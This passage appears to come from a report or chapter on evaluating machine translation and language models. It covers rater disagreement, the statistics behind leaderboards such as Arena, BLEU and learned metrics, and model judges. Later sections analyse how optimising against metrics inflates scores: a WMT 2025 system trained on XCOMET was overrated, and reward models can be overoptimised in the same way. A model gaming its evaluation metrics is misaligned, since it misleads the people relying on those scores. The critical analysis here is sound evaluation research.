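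Their most useful result is that raters disagreed more often when a question lacked information. A separate panel of physicians had labelled some of the questions by type of uncertainty. Raters split on 28.0% of cases where the question was vague or left out necessary context, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. If a parent asks about a dose without giving the child's weight, for example, one physician may assume an average child while another faults the answer for not asking. An evaluator can reduce such disagreement by supplying the missing facts or telling raters what to assume. Most disagreement would remain, because these labels explained only about 3% of its variation. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the rest comes from individual physicians being inconsistent.

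### Experts with different standards

Raters may understand the task, have all the facts and still disagree about what a good answer is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that language models had written to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The researchers measured reliability with an *intraclass correlation*, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations than about answers on ADHD.

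The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether an answer was clear enough about the limits of an AI. One gave 92% of the answers a 2 for this, including 163 of the 170 answers that another gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

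Alpha for this quality was −0.20. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but alpha can be negative without that pattern. In the earlier example with three translations, if the second rater had scored every translation 30 points below the first rater instead of 20, alpha would have been −0.29 even though both raters ranked the translations identically. The psychiatrists may have had very different thresholds without holding opposite opinions about which answers were better.

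Jafari and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that this is a conflict of values that better measurement cannot resolve. A rule stating whether an explicit reminder is required would probably bring the ratings much closer together, even if the psychiatrists still disagreed about the rule. The developer would then make the choice openly instead of leaving it to whichever psychiatrist it hired. Because the study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, it cannot show whether the differences come from schools of thought or from the three individuals.

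Experts cannot always state the standards they use. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine technical experts had given to business proposals. They first adjusted the model using each expert's background and a few scored examples, then added the expert's own account of how they scored. Adding the account made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. The experts may have relied on judgement they couldn't put into words, or the model, a small Llama from 2024 with 8 billion parameters, may have made poor use of the extra text. The experts also wrote their accounts after scoring, so they may have been rationalising.

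The experts' standards also shifted over time. When Lin and colleagues had experts re-score some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same and the rest moved by one point. That 37.5% could be just three scores out of eight, so it is weak evidence of how often experts change their minds. But a developer training a model to imitate an expert should at least check that the expert would still give the same scores.

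### Noise to remove or information to keep

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement as noise around a correct answer. They train the raters, then settle the remaining conflicts by majority vote, discussion or *adjudication*, in which another person decides. This makes sense for a drug dose. If one translator reads 5 ml and another reads 50 ml, at least one of them is wrong, and recording both readings would not be useful.

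Others argue that this approach discards information. Aroyo and Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) rejects the assumption that every item has a single true label, and traces disagreement to ambiguous content, vague guidelines and differences between raters. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, adds that an item may have several plausible answers, and that ignoring this affects how researchers build datasets, train models and evaluate them. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), focus on whose views a majority vote excludes. Most crowd workers are fairly young, for example, so younger raters would usually outvote older ones on how a text treats ageing. The paper proposes training a model to predict each rater's answer separately.

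Kraus and Kroll suggest that the right approach to disagreement depends on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one correct answer, so any disagreement means someone made a mistake. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on raters' beliefs and experience, so reasonable raters will differ. They add that even subjective ratings contain some noise. A client who treats every disagreement as a valuable perspective will therefore keep careless clicks along with considered opinions.

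A client can investigate why its raters disagree by returning some disputed items to them, first without comment and then with their colleagues' reasons. If raters contradict their earlier answers, or quickly accept a correction when shown the source text, the disagreement was mostly noise, and training and adjudication are the right response. If they repeat their answers and still disagree once they understand the instructions, the context and their colleagues' reasons, the disagreement is more likely to be worth keeping. This is more likely still if the same split appears among several raters who share a background or professional approach. Discussion alone is weaker evidence because a junior translator may give way to a senior one without being persuaded.

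Clients should keep every individual rating, because an average can hide disagreement. An average of 3 can come from three raters who all chose 3 or from three who chose 1, 3 and 5. Developers lose the same information when they reduce training data to one label per item.

### When raters agree and are wrong

Kraus and Kroll retell how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, classified television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting their raters to agree and achieved this with strict rules, but the resulting ratings put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would accept that grouping, so the ratings were reliable but not valid.

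Raters can also share a bias that nobody taught them, as crowd workers may when they favour literal translations. Language models used as raters are especially prone to this. In Mao's *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models judged whether later research had answered a set of scientific questions. Kappa was only 0.17 between two people but 0.60 between leading models. It was no higher than 0.26 between the models and the professional rater, so the models' agreement with each other was weak evidence that their judgements were right. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two models judging literature reviews agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality, including those on which they matched experts poorly. The paper suggests that both models favoured polished writing over well-supported claims.

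Raters can also agree when the scale is faulty. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer questions about social media comments on a five-point scale. The models' answers on whether a comment called for violence had an alpha of 0.76, above the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. But the Rasch model's thresholds were out of order, so a higher mark did not consistently require a more violent comment.

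A client can plant errors to check whether raters miss the same ones. The hospital's staff cannot read Somali, but they can find "5 ml" on a translated page and change it to "50 ml". If both translators miss the same planted errors, their agreement about the rest of the page is no evidence that the doses are right.

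## Turning ratings into a ranking

Suppose three translators score two systems' versions of the same leaflet from 0 to 100.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| First translator | 90 | 80 |
| Second translator | 70 | 65 |
| Third translator | 30 | 70 |
| **Average** | 63.3 | 71.7 |

X wins by two votes to one, but Y has the higher average. If the hospital used the median (the middle of each system's three scores), the systems would tie at 70.

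Averaging makes sense if a 10-point gap means about the same thing whichever rater gives it. The third translator's gap of 40 points outweighs the other two, as it should if that translator alone noticed a wrong dose. Voting makes sense if raters can tell which version is better but use the scale so differently that the size of a gap means little. It limits the damage one careless rater can do, but gives no extra weight to the one person who found a serious error. With three raters, the hospital can ask the third what was wrong, but with hundreds it needs a rule for combining their ratings.

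### Adjusting for harsh raters

WMT's standardised scores, or *z-scores*, show how many standard deviations each score lies above or below the rater's own average. They reduce the influence of raters who spread their scores widely, which makes them a compromise between averaging and voting. If the six scores above were the only ones, each translator's preferred version would get a z-score of 1 and the other −1, however large the gap, and X would win again. Raters normally score dozens of segments, so the effect is milder in practice.

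Standardising seems to have helped in WMT's 2020 Chinese–English evaluation. The z-scores put 18 of the 28 pairs of machine systems in the same order as the professionals' error marking, while the raw averages did so for only 9. Standardising also moved VolcTrans, which the professionals ranked highest among the machines, from fifth to first. But the raw averages were so close together that luck may explain some of the improvement.

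Z-scores can mislead when raters have seen different material. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, imagines a rater who scores four sentences. If the scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, a 50 becomes a z-score of 0. If they are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the 50 becomes 0.39, and if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100, it becomes −0.39. The same translation therefore gets a higher z-score when the others its rater saw are worse. A low average can come from a harsh rater or from bad translations, and standardising removes the effect of both.

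This became a problem for WMT when it started showing raters whole documents in 2019. Until then, a batch of 100 segments had usually included output from every system, so each system was rated alongside much the same set of others. Whole documents filled more of each batch, so a batch could no longer cover every system. In the 2019 English–Lithuanian evaluation, one system appeared in 51 batches but shared at most 31 of them with any other system.

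Knowles tested how much this mattered by deleting the scores of the human translations and recalculating WMT's rankings for 2018 to 2020. If standardising corrected only for raters' harshness, the machine systems should have stayed in the same order.

| | Segments without their documents | Segments within documents |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings recalculated | 21 | 25 |
| Order of systems changed | 4 | 18 |
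| Statistically separate groups changed | 1 | 12 |

Many of the changes were small, such as two close systems trading places. Deleting scores also leaves less data, which could make a ranking less stable, so Knowles ran another test that kept the human translations but divided their scores by a number between 1.25 and 10. In the 2020 English–German evaluation, the system AFRL had originally finished slightly, but not significantly, ahead of another system, PROMT_NMT. Dividing the human translations' scores by 1.25 or 1.5 put AFRL significantly ahead, and dividing them by 2 put PROMT_NMT significantly ahead, although neither system's raw scores had changed. In the same test on the Chinese–English ratings, VolcTrans no longer held first place alone.

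Knowles suggests that all raters could first score the same set of translations, which would show how harsh each rater is. A simpler step is to score every system on the same documents. In 2025 WMT used plain averages for its official scores, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

### Counting wins

Asking raters to order translations avoids harsh scores, but the organisers still have to combine thousands of small orderings into one ranking. When WMT used rankings, a rater ordered five translations of a sentence at a time, with ties allowed, which gave ten comparisons between pairs of systems. In 2010 a system's official score was the share of its comparisons that it won or tied.

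*A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) showed that the treatment of ties could change the winner. Its main example compares a research system, CU-BOJAR, with a commercial one, PC-TRANS, in the English–Czech evaluation. The last row of the table follows from the paper's percentages.

| How ties count | CU-BOJAR | PC-TRANS |
|---|---|---|
| As wins (the official rule) | 65.6% | 62.1% |
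| As losses | 45.0% | 49.4% |
| Not at all | 56.7% | 56.6% |

CU-BOJAR tied in about a fifth of its comparisons and PC-TRANS in about an eighth. PC-TRANS's developers had built it from different resources, so its output probably looked less like the other systems'. A system that resembles its competitors ties more often, which raises its score if ties count as wins and lowers it if they count as losses. Bojar and colleagues recommended leaving ties out, which makes these two systems almost exactly level.

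A system's score also depended on which other systems it was compared with. When raters saw CU-BOJAR and CU-TECTO together, they preferred CU-TECTO by 37 to 29 with 15 ties, yet CU-TECTO had the lower official score. Bojar and colleagues had six people, including the main developers of both systems, compare the two again on the 63 sentences involved without knowing which was which. They chose CU-BOJAR 125 times and CU-TECTO 118 times, and called both translations wrong 110 times. All six agreed on only 24% of the sentences, so it's possible that neither system was better. The original ratings were also inconsistent, with one rater placing identical Czech sentences from two systems second and fifth on one occasion, and fifth and fourth on another.

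Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, argued that ranking systems by any share of wins is unfair when they have faced different opponents. In one example, raters always prefer A to B, B to C and C to D, so the right order is A, B, C, D. But B meets A three times and C and D once each, so it wins two comparisons out of five. C meets A and B once each and D twice, so it wins two out of four and ranks above B.

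Lopez looked instead for the order that contradicted the fewest judgements. If raters preferred one system to another by 37 to 29, an order that reverses the two gets a penalty of 8. Lopez added up these penalties for 25 evaluations from 2010 and 2011.

| Ranking rule | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Wins and ties (official) | 1,140 |
| Wins only, ignoring comparisons with the human translation | 1,215 |
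| Wins with ties left out, as Bojar and colleagues recommended | 979 |
| Lopez's order | 396 |

Lopez's method minimises the cost, so its order was bound to have the lowest. That order may not be the true one, because many of the preferences it follows rest on a margin of one or two votes. But it does reveal some strange official results. In 2011 the official formula ranked an English–Czech system called CU-MARECEK third, although it had beaten every other system head to head.

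In 16 of the 25 evaluations, no order could agree with every head-to-head result, because the results contained cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A cycle can arise by chance, but also when every rater is consistent. If one rater ranks the three A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, the result is this same cycle, with each win by two votes to one. Lopez therefore questioned whether WMT should publish a complete order.

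### The Bradley–Terry model

A statistical model can allow for the strength of each system's opponents. WMT later adopted one called TrueSkill. Leaderboards for language models often use a simpler one, the *Bradley–Terry model*, which developers also use to train reward models. It gives each system a strength and assumes that

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

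A program then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and D beats C, each in 75 out of 100 comparisons.

| System | Opponents | Comparisons won | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 75% | 9 |
| B | A and C | 50% | 3 |
| D | C | 75% | 3 |
| C | B and D | 25% | 1 |

A and D won the same share of their comparisons, but A faced a stronger opponent, so the model puts A well ahead and D level with B. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so setting C's strength to 1 is arbitrary. The model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, since 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, although the two were never compared.

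That prediction depends on quality being a single scale, and cycles break this assumption. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40, the model gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for each pair. If A beats B by 70 to 30 instead, A has 110 wins in total, C has 100 and B has 90. When every pair has been compared equally often, the model ranks systems by total wins, so the order is A, C, B. Raters preferred C to A and B to C, but the ranking reverses both preferences. A client choosing between two particular systems should therefore ask for their head-to-head result, and the number of comparisons behind it, as well as their overall scores.

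### Significance, rank ranges and clusters

WMT 2025 sorted the systems by average score and then tested which differences were significant at the usual 5% level. It used the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which takes the difference between two systems' scores on each segment. The test ranks these differences by size, ignoring which system was ahead, and then adds up the ranks of the segments each system won. The further apart the two totals are, the less likely chance alone would produce such a gap.

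Each system also has a *rank range*. To find it, the organisers start at the system's own position and move up the list until they reach a system that is significantly different, stopping just short of it. They do the same going down. A *cluster* is a group of systems whose rank ranges do not overlap with those of any system outside it. These are the top four systems for Czech into Ukrainian:

| System | Average score | Rank range |
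|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 1–2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.1 | 1–3 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 91.8 | 2–3 |
| GemTrans | 90.2 | 4–8 |

Gemini was significantly better than Shy-hunyuan-MT, so its range stops at 2. But GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly from either system, and its range overlaps with both of theirs, so all three share the top cluster. Two systems can therefore share a cluster even though the test found a difference between them.

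The test and the average can also disagree. Suppose A scores 1 point higher than B on 97 segments and 100 points lower on the other three. B's average is about 2 points higher. But the test ranks the differences by size, so A's three losses get the three highest ranks however large they are. The ranks add up to 4,753 for A and 297 for B, so the test strongly favours A.

Because the test depends on how consistent a lead is, a small lead can be significant when a larger one is not. For English into Bhojpuri, the human translation averaged 92.6 and a system called Algharb averaged 91.1, but the test found no significant difference between them. It did find one between Algharb and Wenyiil, which averaged 90.9. Few clients would care about a difference of 0.2 points, even if it is significant.

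Running many tests also produces false alarms. Nineteen systems make 171 pairs, and if all nineteen were equally good, a 5% threshold would still flag eight or nine pairs as different. Lopez made this objection to WMT's 2011 results, which included more than 2,000 such comparisons, and recommended statistical methods that adjust for the number of tests.

### How many ratings are enough

The closer two systems are, the more ratings it takes to separate them. If every system translates the same segments, the number of segments needed for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference is roughly

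n = 7.85 × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the true gap between the systems' averages, and σ is the standard deviation across segments of the difference between their scores. If σ is 20 points, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 785 segments, and detecting a gap half that size takes four times as many, about 3,140.

Freitag and colleagues estimated how many ratings it takes to rank ten systems. They used their professionals' error marks to simulate smaller evaluations, then checked how closely each one reproduced the full ranking. They aimed for an average rank correlation of 0.9, which means that about two of the 45 pairs are ordered differently. This took 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. The Chinese–English systems probably needed more ratings because they were similar, with six of the eight machine systems within 0.4 error points of each other.

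These estimates treat the full set of ratings as the truth, so they show how many ratings it takes to reproduce those raters' ranking, which may be wrong. They also apply to MQM ratings that each cover roughly one sentence. WMT 2025 collected only 326 to 450 ratings per system for the languages it evaluated with ESA, but its segments were much longer.

A client comparing systems that differ greatly needs far fewer passages. Ten or twenty would usually be enough to reveal a gap as wide as the one between machine and professional translations into Somali in Seattle, but not to estimate an error rate precisely.

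A ranking's accuracy also depends on how the evaluator spreads the ratings across documents. With 900 ratings in total, Freitag and colleagues got more accurate rankings from three consecutive sentences in each of many documents than from longer extracts of fewer documents. Neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic and style, so each extra one adds less new information.

### Why every system should translate the same segments

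Freitag and colleagues found that all the machine systems tended to struggle with the same documents, and Knowles found a similar pattern in English–Lithuanian translation. If raters score one system on easy documents and another on hard ones, the ranking partly reflects how hard the documents were.

Using the same segments removes most of this noise. The variance of the difference between two systems' scores is

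variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Covariance measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose each system's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, or a variance of 400. If the systems are rated on different segments, the covariance is zero and the difference between their scores has a variance of 800. If they are rated on the same segments and their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the covariance is 300 and the variance of the difference falls to 200. The evaluator then needs only a quarter as many ratings for the same precision.

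*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied how to divide the work among raters. Thirteen professional translators used MQM to produce nearly 140,000 segment ratings of translations from English into German and Chinese. For each document, three of them rated every system's version. The researchers could then simulate many smaller evaluations by choosing which rater's marks to use, and see how often the result held up.

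They compared pairs of simulated evaluations run in the same way. The *stable ranking probability* is the share of pairs in which every significant difference in one evaluation points in the same direction in the other. This measure is strict because a single reversal among the significant differences makes a pair fail, even if the two evaluations agree about everything else.

Giving one rater all the systems' versions of a document helped most. For German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations without such a rule. Giving each rater the same number of translations from each system, but from different documents, helped less, because a rater may be harsh about legal texts and lenient about sport. Only the first arrangement ensures that a rater's harshness on a given text affects every system equally.

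When one rater scored all versions of a document, z-scores added only a little stability, so Riley and colleagues recommend them only weakly. Z-scores helped much more when the work was badly distributed among raters. That makes them more useful to an evaluator who has already collected ratings without a good plan, though Knowles's warning about raters who saw different material still applies.

For a fixed budget, rating many documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. A missed error matters less to a ranking if the rater misses similar errors in every system's work, so this result can be consistent with the evidence that a second translator finds many errors the first one missed. A hospital that needs to know whether a particular leaflet is safe should still pay for a second reader.

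Riley and colleagues could not settle whether all raters should do equal amounts of work. Results were more stable with equal shares for German but with very unequal shares for Chinese. The Chinese raters disagreed more about individual documents but agreed more about the systems overall, so it mattered little which of them did most of the work. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, together with training to reduce differences between raters. When one person does most of the rating, the ranking can be repeatable but still wrong, especially if that person has unusual tastes.

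### The Arena leaderboard

Arena, the public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, can hardly follow this advice, because its users choose their own questions and each vote usually concerns a different one. Users do not know which two models they are comparing, according to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), and their votes determine each model's score on the leaderboard.

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, converted to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players:

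score = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + a constant

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests against the lower-ranked model. In the earlier example, strengths of 9 for A and 3 for B would put them about 191 points apart.

Voters may choose an answer because it is longer or more neatly laid out. The model can allow for this with an extra term:

log-odds that A wins = log(strength of A / strength of B) + b × (how much longer A's answer is)

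A program estimates from all the votes how much voters favor longer answers, and it can also estimate the effects of headings, lists and bold text. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.41, and voters' preference for longer answers accounts for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%, so most of A's lead came from length.

In August 2024, Arena's operators introduced a correction for the length and layout of answers. The corrected score estimates which model would win if both wrote answers of similar length and layout. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The correction helps developers who suspect that voters are rewarding padding, but it can also underrate a model whose answers are longer for a good reason, such as including a warning the other model left out.

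*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries in the period it covers. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the published results are a fair sample, and choosing the best of several scores violates that assumption. In the paper's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. In its experiments on the real Arena, submitting several versions could bring an advantage even when they were identical.

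Luck alone would not normally produce a gain of 100 points. A model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of ten identical versions would score about 10 points too high on average, because the highest of ten random draws is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A gain of 100 points would require the ten scores to have a standard deviation of about 65. So the simulated gain must come either from scores based on very few votes or from real differences in how much voters liked the versions.

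Discarding the earlier votes and collecting new ones on the chosen version would remove the part of the gain due to luck, but not the advantage of having had ten attempts at pleasing Arena's voters when a competitor had one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that models may become too closely fitted to the formats and topics popular on the leaderboard, and repeated private testing gives developers a way to fit them that way.

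The operators replied that they invite all developers to submit more models for testing, and that a developer who submits fewer is not being treated unfairly. An open invitation makes the ranking fairer among companies that can afford to build many versions, but a reader of the leaderboard sees one score and still cannot tell whether it was the only attempt or the best of ten.

A hospital can face the same problem when a translation company presents an impressive trial. The hospital should ask how many versions the company tested and whether it left out any results. Its own raters should then score the chosen version on leaflets the company has never seen.

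## Replacing raters with metrics and model judges

Having translators score every new version of a system is slow and expensive, so developers usually rely on programs that score translations in seconds. In 2025, WMT had more systems than people could rate, so it used these automatic metrics to choose about 18 per language pair for human evaluation. For the rest, often more than half, the automatic ranking was the official result, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

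### Counting matching words

For many years the standard metric was BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. It measures how much of a translation's wording also appears in a reference translation. A program finds the share of the output's single words that occur in the reference (p₁), then the share of its two-word sequences (p₂), three-word sequences (p₃) and four-word sequences (p₄). The score is

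BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The penalty lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. Otherwise it is 1 and has no effect. Without it, a system could score well by leaving out everything difficult.

Suppose the reference is "Give your child 5 ml twice a day after meals". The table shows the scores for two outputs. As is usual, the scores ignore capitals and punctuation and are multiplied by 100.

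| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give your child 5 ml twice a day before meals | 9/10 | 7/9 | 6/8 | 5/7 | 78 |
| After meals, give your child 5 ml two times a day | 9/11 | 6/10 | 3/9 | 2/8 | 45 |

The first output gives parents the wrong time for the medicine, yet it scores far higher than the second, which is correct. Developers calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where chance errors like this partly cancel out unless one system regularly words things differently from the reference.

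Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) documented such cases in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. In a US government evaluation of Arabic–English translation, the entry that human raters put first came sixth on BLEU. English speakers who did not know Arabic had produced that entry by editing machine output. BLEU also greatly underrated Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, compared with systems that had learned phrases from existing translations. The phrase-based systems had an advantage because they tended to reuse human translators' wording, whether or not it was right in context.

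Researchers kept using BLEU partly because its scores correlated well with human scores across systems. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that one or two very bad systems can account for most of such a correlation.

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 30 |
| B | 82 | 31 |
| C | 81 | 32 |
| D | 80 | 33 |
| E | 40 | 10 |

The metric ranks the first four systems in the reverse of the raters' order, so its correlation with the raters for those systems is −1. Adding E raises the correlation to 0.98, but a developer who relied on the metric to choose between A and D would still pick the worse system. Mathur and colleagues recommended removing outliers such as E before calculating the correlation, and checking how often a metric and the raters agree about pairs of systems.

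### Metrics that learn from ratings

Newer metrics such as COMET and MetricX do not count matching words. Their developers start with a language model that can already process many languages. They give it a source text, a translation and usually a reference, and have it predict a score. Training then adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to the scores that human raters gave, for example by minimising the average of

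(predicted score − human score)²

A metric trained this way can learn that "two times a day" means the same as "twice a day". Some versions, called *quality estimation* metrics, need only the source and the translation.

A learned metric also reproduces its raters' preferences, so if they favoured literal translations, it will probably score those higher too. The most widely used versions of COMET were trained on WMT's direct assessments, while MetricX's developers also used professionals' error marks. The two can therefore rate the same translation differently, partly because different people supplied their training data. Almaghout and colleagues add that learned metrics are limited in how well they handle languages and subjects they were not trained on. A metric trained mostly on ratings of news may be unreliable for a discharge leaflet.

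Even so, most metrics agreed with the professionals in Freitag and colleagues' data better than WMT's own human scores did, though those scores agreed poorly with the professionals. Learned metrics may also have benefited from being trained on thousands of ratings. Like a vote among many raters, this cancels out careless ratings but doesn't correct mistakes that most raters make.

### The automatic winner at WMT 2025

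WMT's 2025 ranking combined five metrics for most languages (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). Three were learned metrics: MetricX, XCOMET (a version of COMET that also marks errors) and CometKiwi, which needs no reference translation. The other two were model judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, which each scored the translations using a prompt called GEMBA. The organisers put the five sets of scores on a common scale and averaged them.

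Before the human results were available, Kocmi and colleagues warned that some developers had optimised their systems for these metrics, which could inflate the scores. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for every human-evaluated language pair except English–Bhojpuri, but human raters placed it in the top group for only three of the 16 pairs. The table gives its results for six pairs where it led the automatic ranking. Korean scores are error points, so lower is better.

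| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT's human score | Best human score | Rank range with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 2.5 | 1.9 (human translation) | 1–3 |
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1–4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 83.1 (human translation) | 5–6 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 89.2 (human translation) | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 78.5 (human translation) | 11–16 |

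The system was the best of the small, openly available systems in ten language pairs. But a client who read only the automatic ranking would have chosen it for Japanese over several clearly better systems.

The organisers suggest that its training may be the cause. Its developers had used reinforcement learning to raise its scores on a larger version of XCOMET and on GEMBA with another model, DeepSeek V3, as the judge. The separate metric scores for English–Czech partly support this explanation.

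| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 88.7 | 87.1 |
| GEMBA with GPT-4.1 | 91.5 | 89.4 |
| GEMBA with Command A | 83.8 | 83.7 |
| XCOMET | 0.574 | 0.639 |
| CometKiwi | 0.633 | 0.658 |
| MetricX (closer to 0 is better) | −6.2 | −5.5 |

Like the raters, both model judges scored Gemini higher, though the gap was tiny with Command A. Only the three learned metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead. The scores for Egyptian Arabic follow the same pattern. Training on XCOMET therefore seems to have inflated the ranking more than training on GEMBA did, perhaps because the learned metrics have similar training data and so make similar mistakes.

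Training on metrics cannot explain every reversal. For Maasai, the organisers did not trust the usual metrics and used only chrF++, which counts matching characters and words. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on chrF++, but raters placed it sixth. Its developers are unlikely to have trained it on chrF++, so the metric was probably just inaccurate here.

Command A entered both as released and in a version tuned for the competition, so its results show the effect of tuning on a single model. The tuned version generated several candidate translations and chose among them, a step that usually relies on a metric. Raters scored both versions in eight language pairs. The tuned version did better on the automatic ranking in all eight and with raters in six, so most of the improvement was real. But its human score was slightly lower for Czech–German, and for Egyptian Arabic it fell from 74.0 to 34.6. The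 metrics did not sufficiently penalise systems for writing Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic.

### Why optimising a metric spoils it

A metric's score combines real quality with the metric's own error. When nobody has optimised for the metric, its errors raise some translations' scores and lower others, and they partly cancel out over a test set. When a developer selects translations by score, the selection favours those the metric overrates.

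Suppose a system writes ten versions of each sentence and keeps the one with the highest metric score. If quality and the metric's error vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the chosen versions will score about 22 points above average but will be only about 11 points better. Reinforcement learning can make this overestimate worse, because it changes what the system writes and can introduce kinds of errors that the metric's training data didn't cover. Developers who train language models with reward models face the same problem.

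A different metric that makes the same mistakes would also show the full 22-point gain, including the half that is false. Kocmi and colleagues averaged several metrics to reduce this problem, but they note that learned metrics' scores often correlate highly with each other. A developer who has trained on one metric should therefore have people check the result, even if other metrics also show an improvement.

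### Language models as judges

A model judge needs no training on ratings. GEMBA, for example, gives a language model the source, the translation, and instructions to find errors and assign a score. Users can change what the judge measures just by editing the prompt.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and others in which GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time about which chatbot answer was better. The study also found that model judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers they wrote themselves. A tester can detect position bias by running each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. The other two biases are harder to remove, because a longer answer or the judge's own answer may really be better.

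The examples in the prompt also affect how well a model judge performs. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, studied judges that mark errors in English–Russian translations. They compared the judges' marks with those of professional linguists, using a score that combined the share of the linguists' marked errors that the judge found with the share of its own marks that were right. Without examples, their best prompt scored 39.3 out of 100. Adding examples based on WMT's published ratings lowered the score to 37.0, while adding examples that several linguists had agreed on raised it. A handful of examples can therefore pass the faults of earlier raters on to a judge.

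Their strongest judge combined the marks of three language models. It scored 52.1, while the linguists scored 45.5 when matched against each other. It cost about a twentieth as much as the linguists and found 82% of serious errors, compared with 65% for a linguist. But it agreed with the linguists on which of two translations had the better overall MQM score 69% of the time, while they agreed with each other 75% of the time. Popov and colleagues chose the design by comparing variants on these same translations, which may overstate its performance, although several of their design choices also worked in other language pairs.

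Almaghout and colleagues compared four less elaborate judges with human raters across many more languages. They used WMT 2025's ESA scores for 44 combinations of language pair and text type. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in eight combinations and significantly worse in 20. The other 16 showed no significant difference, but as with claims of human parity, that does not show that the judge was as good as the raters. In some of the eight combinations where the judge did better, the main reason may be that the raters seldom agreed with each other, which made their level of agreement easier to exceed.

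The judges had the most trouble with minor errors, which matter more as systems improve and major errors become rarer. Their agreement with human raters was worse than chance on Egyptian Arabic, because they gave high scores to translations in the wrong variety of Arabic. About 60% of the translations had this problem, and human raters gave them zero, as the judges had been instructed to do.

A hospital that needs Somali translations should not assume that a model judge that works in German will also work in Somali. In WMT's results, GPT-4.1 and Command A gave the same human translation into Icelandic scores that were 15 points apart. Command A, which its developers had not optimised for Icelandic, gave the lower score, yet human raters ranked that translation first.

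### Model judges against Rwandan clinicians

Agreement between model judges and people varies across medical studies. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that it ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks, such as checking clinical documentation, and from 0.47 to 0.71 on complex tasks, such as diagnosis and safety. The lower range was similar to agreement between physicians.

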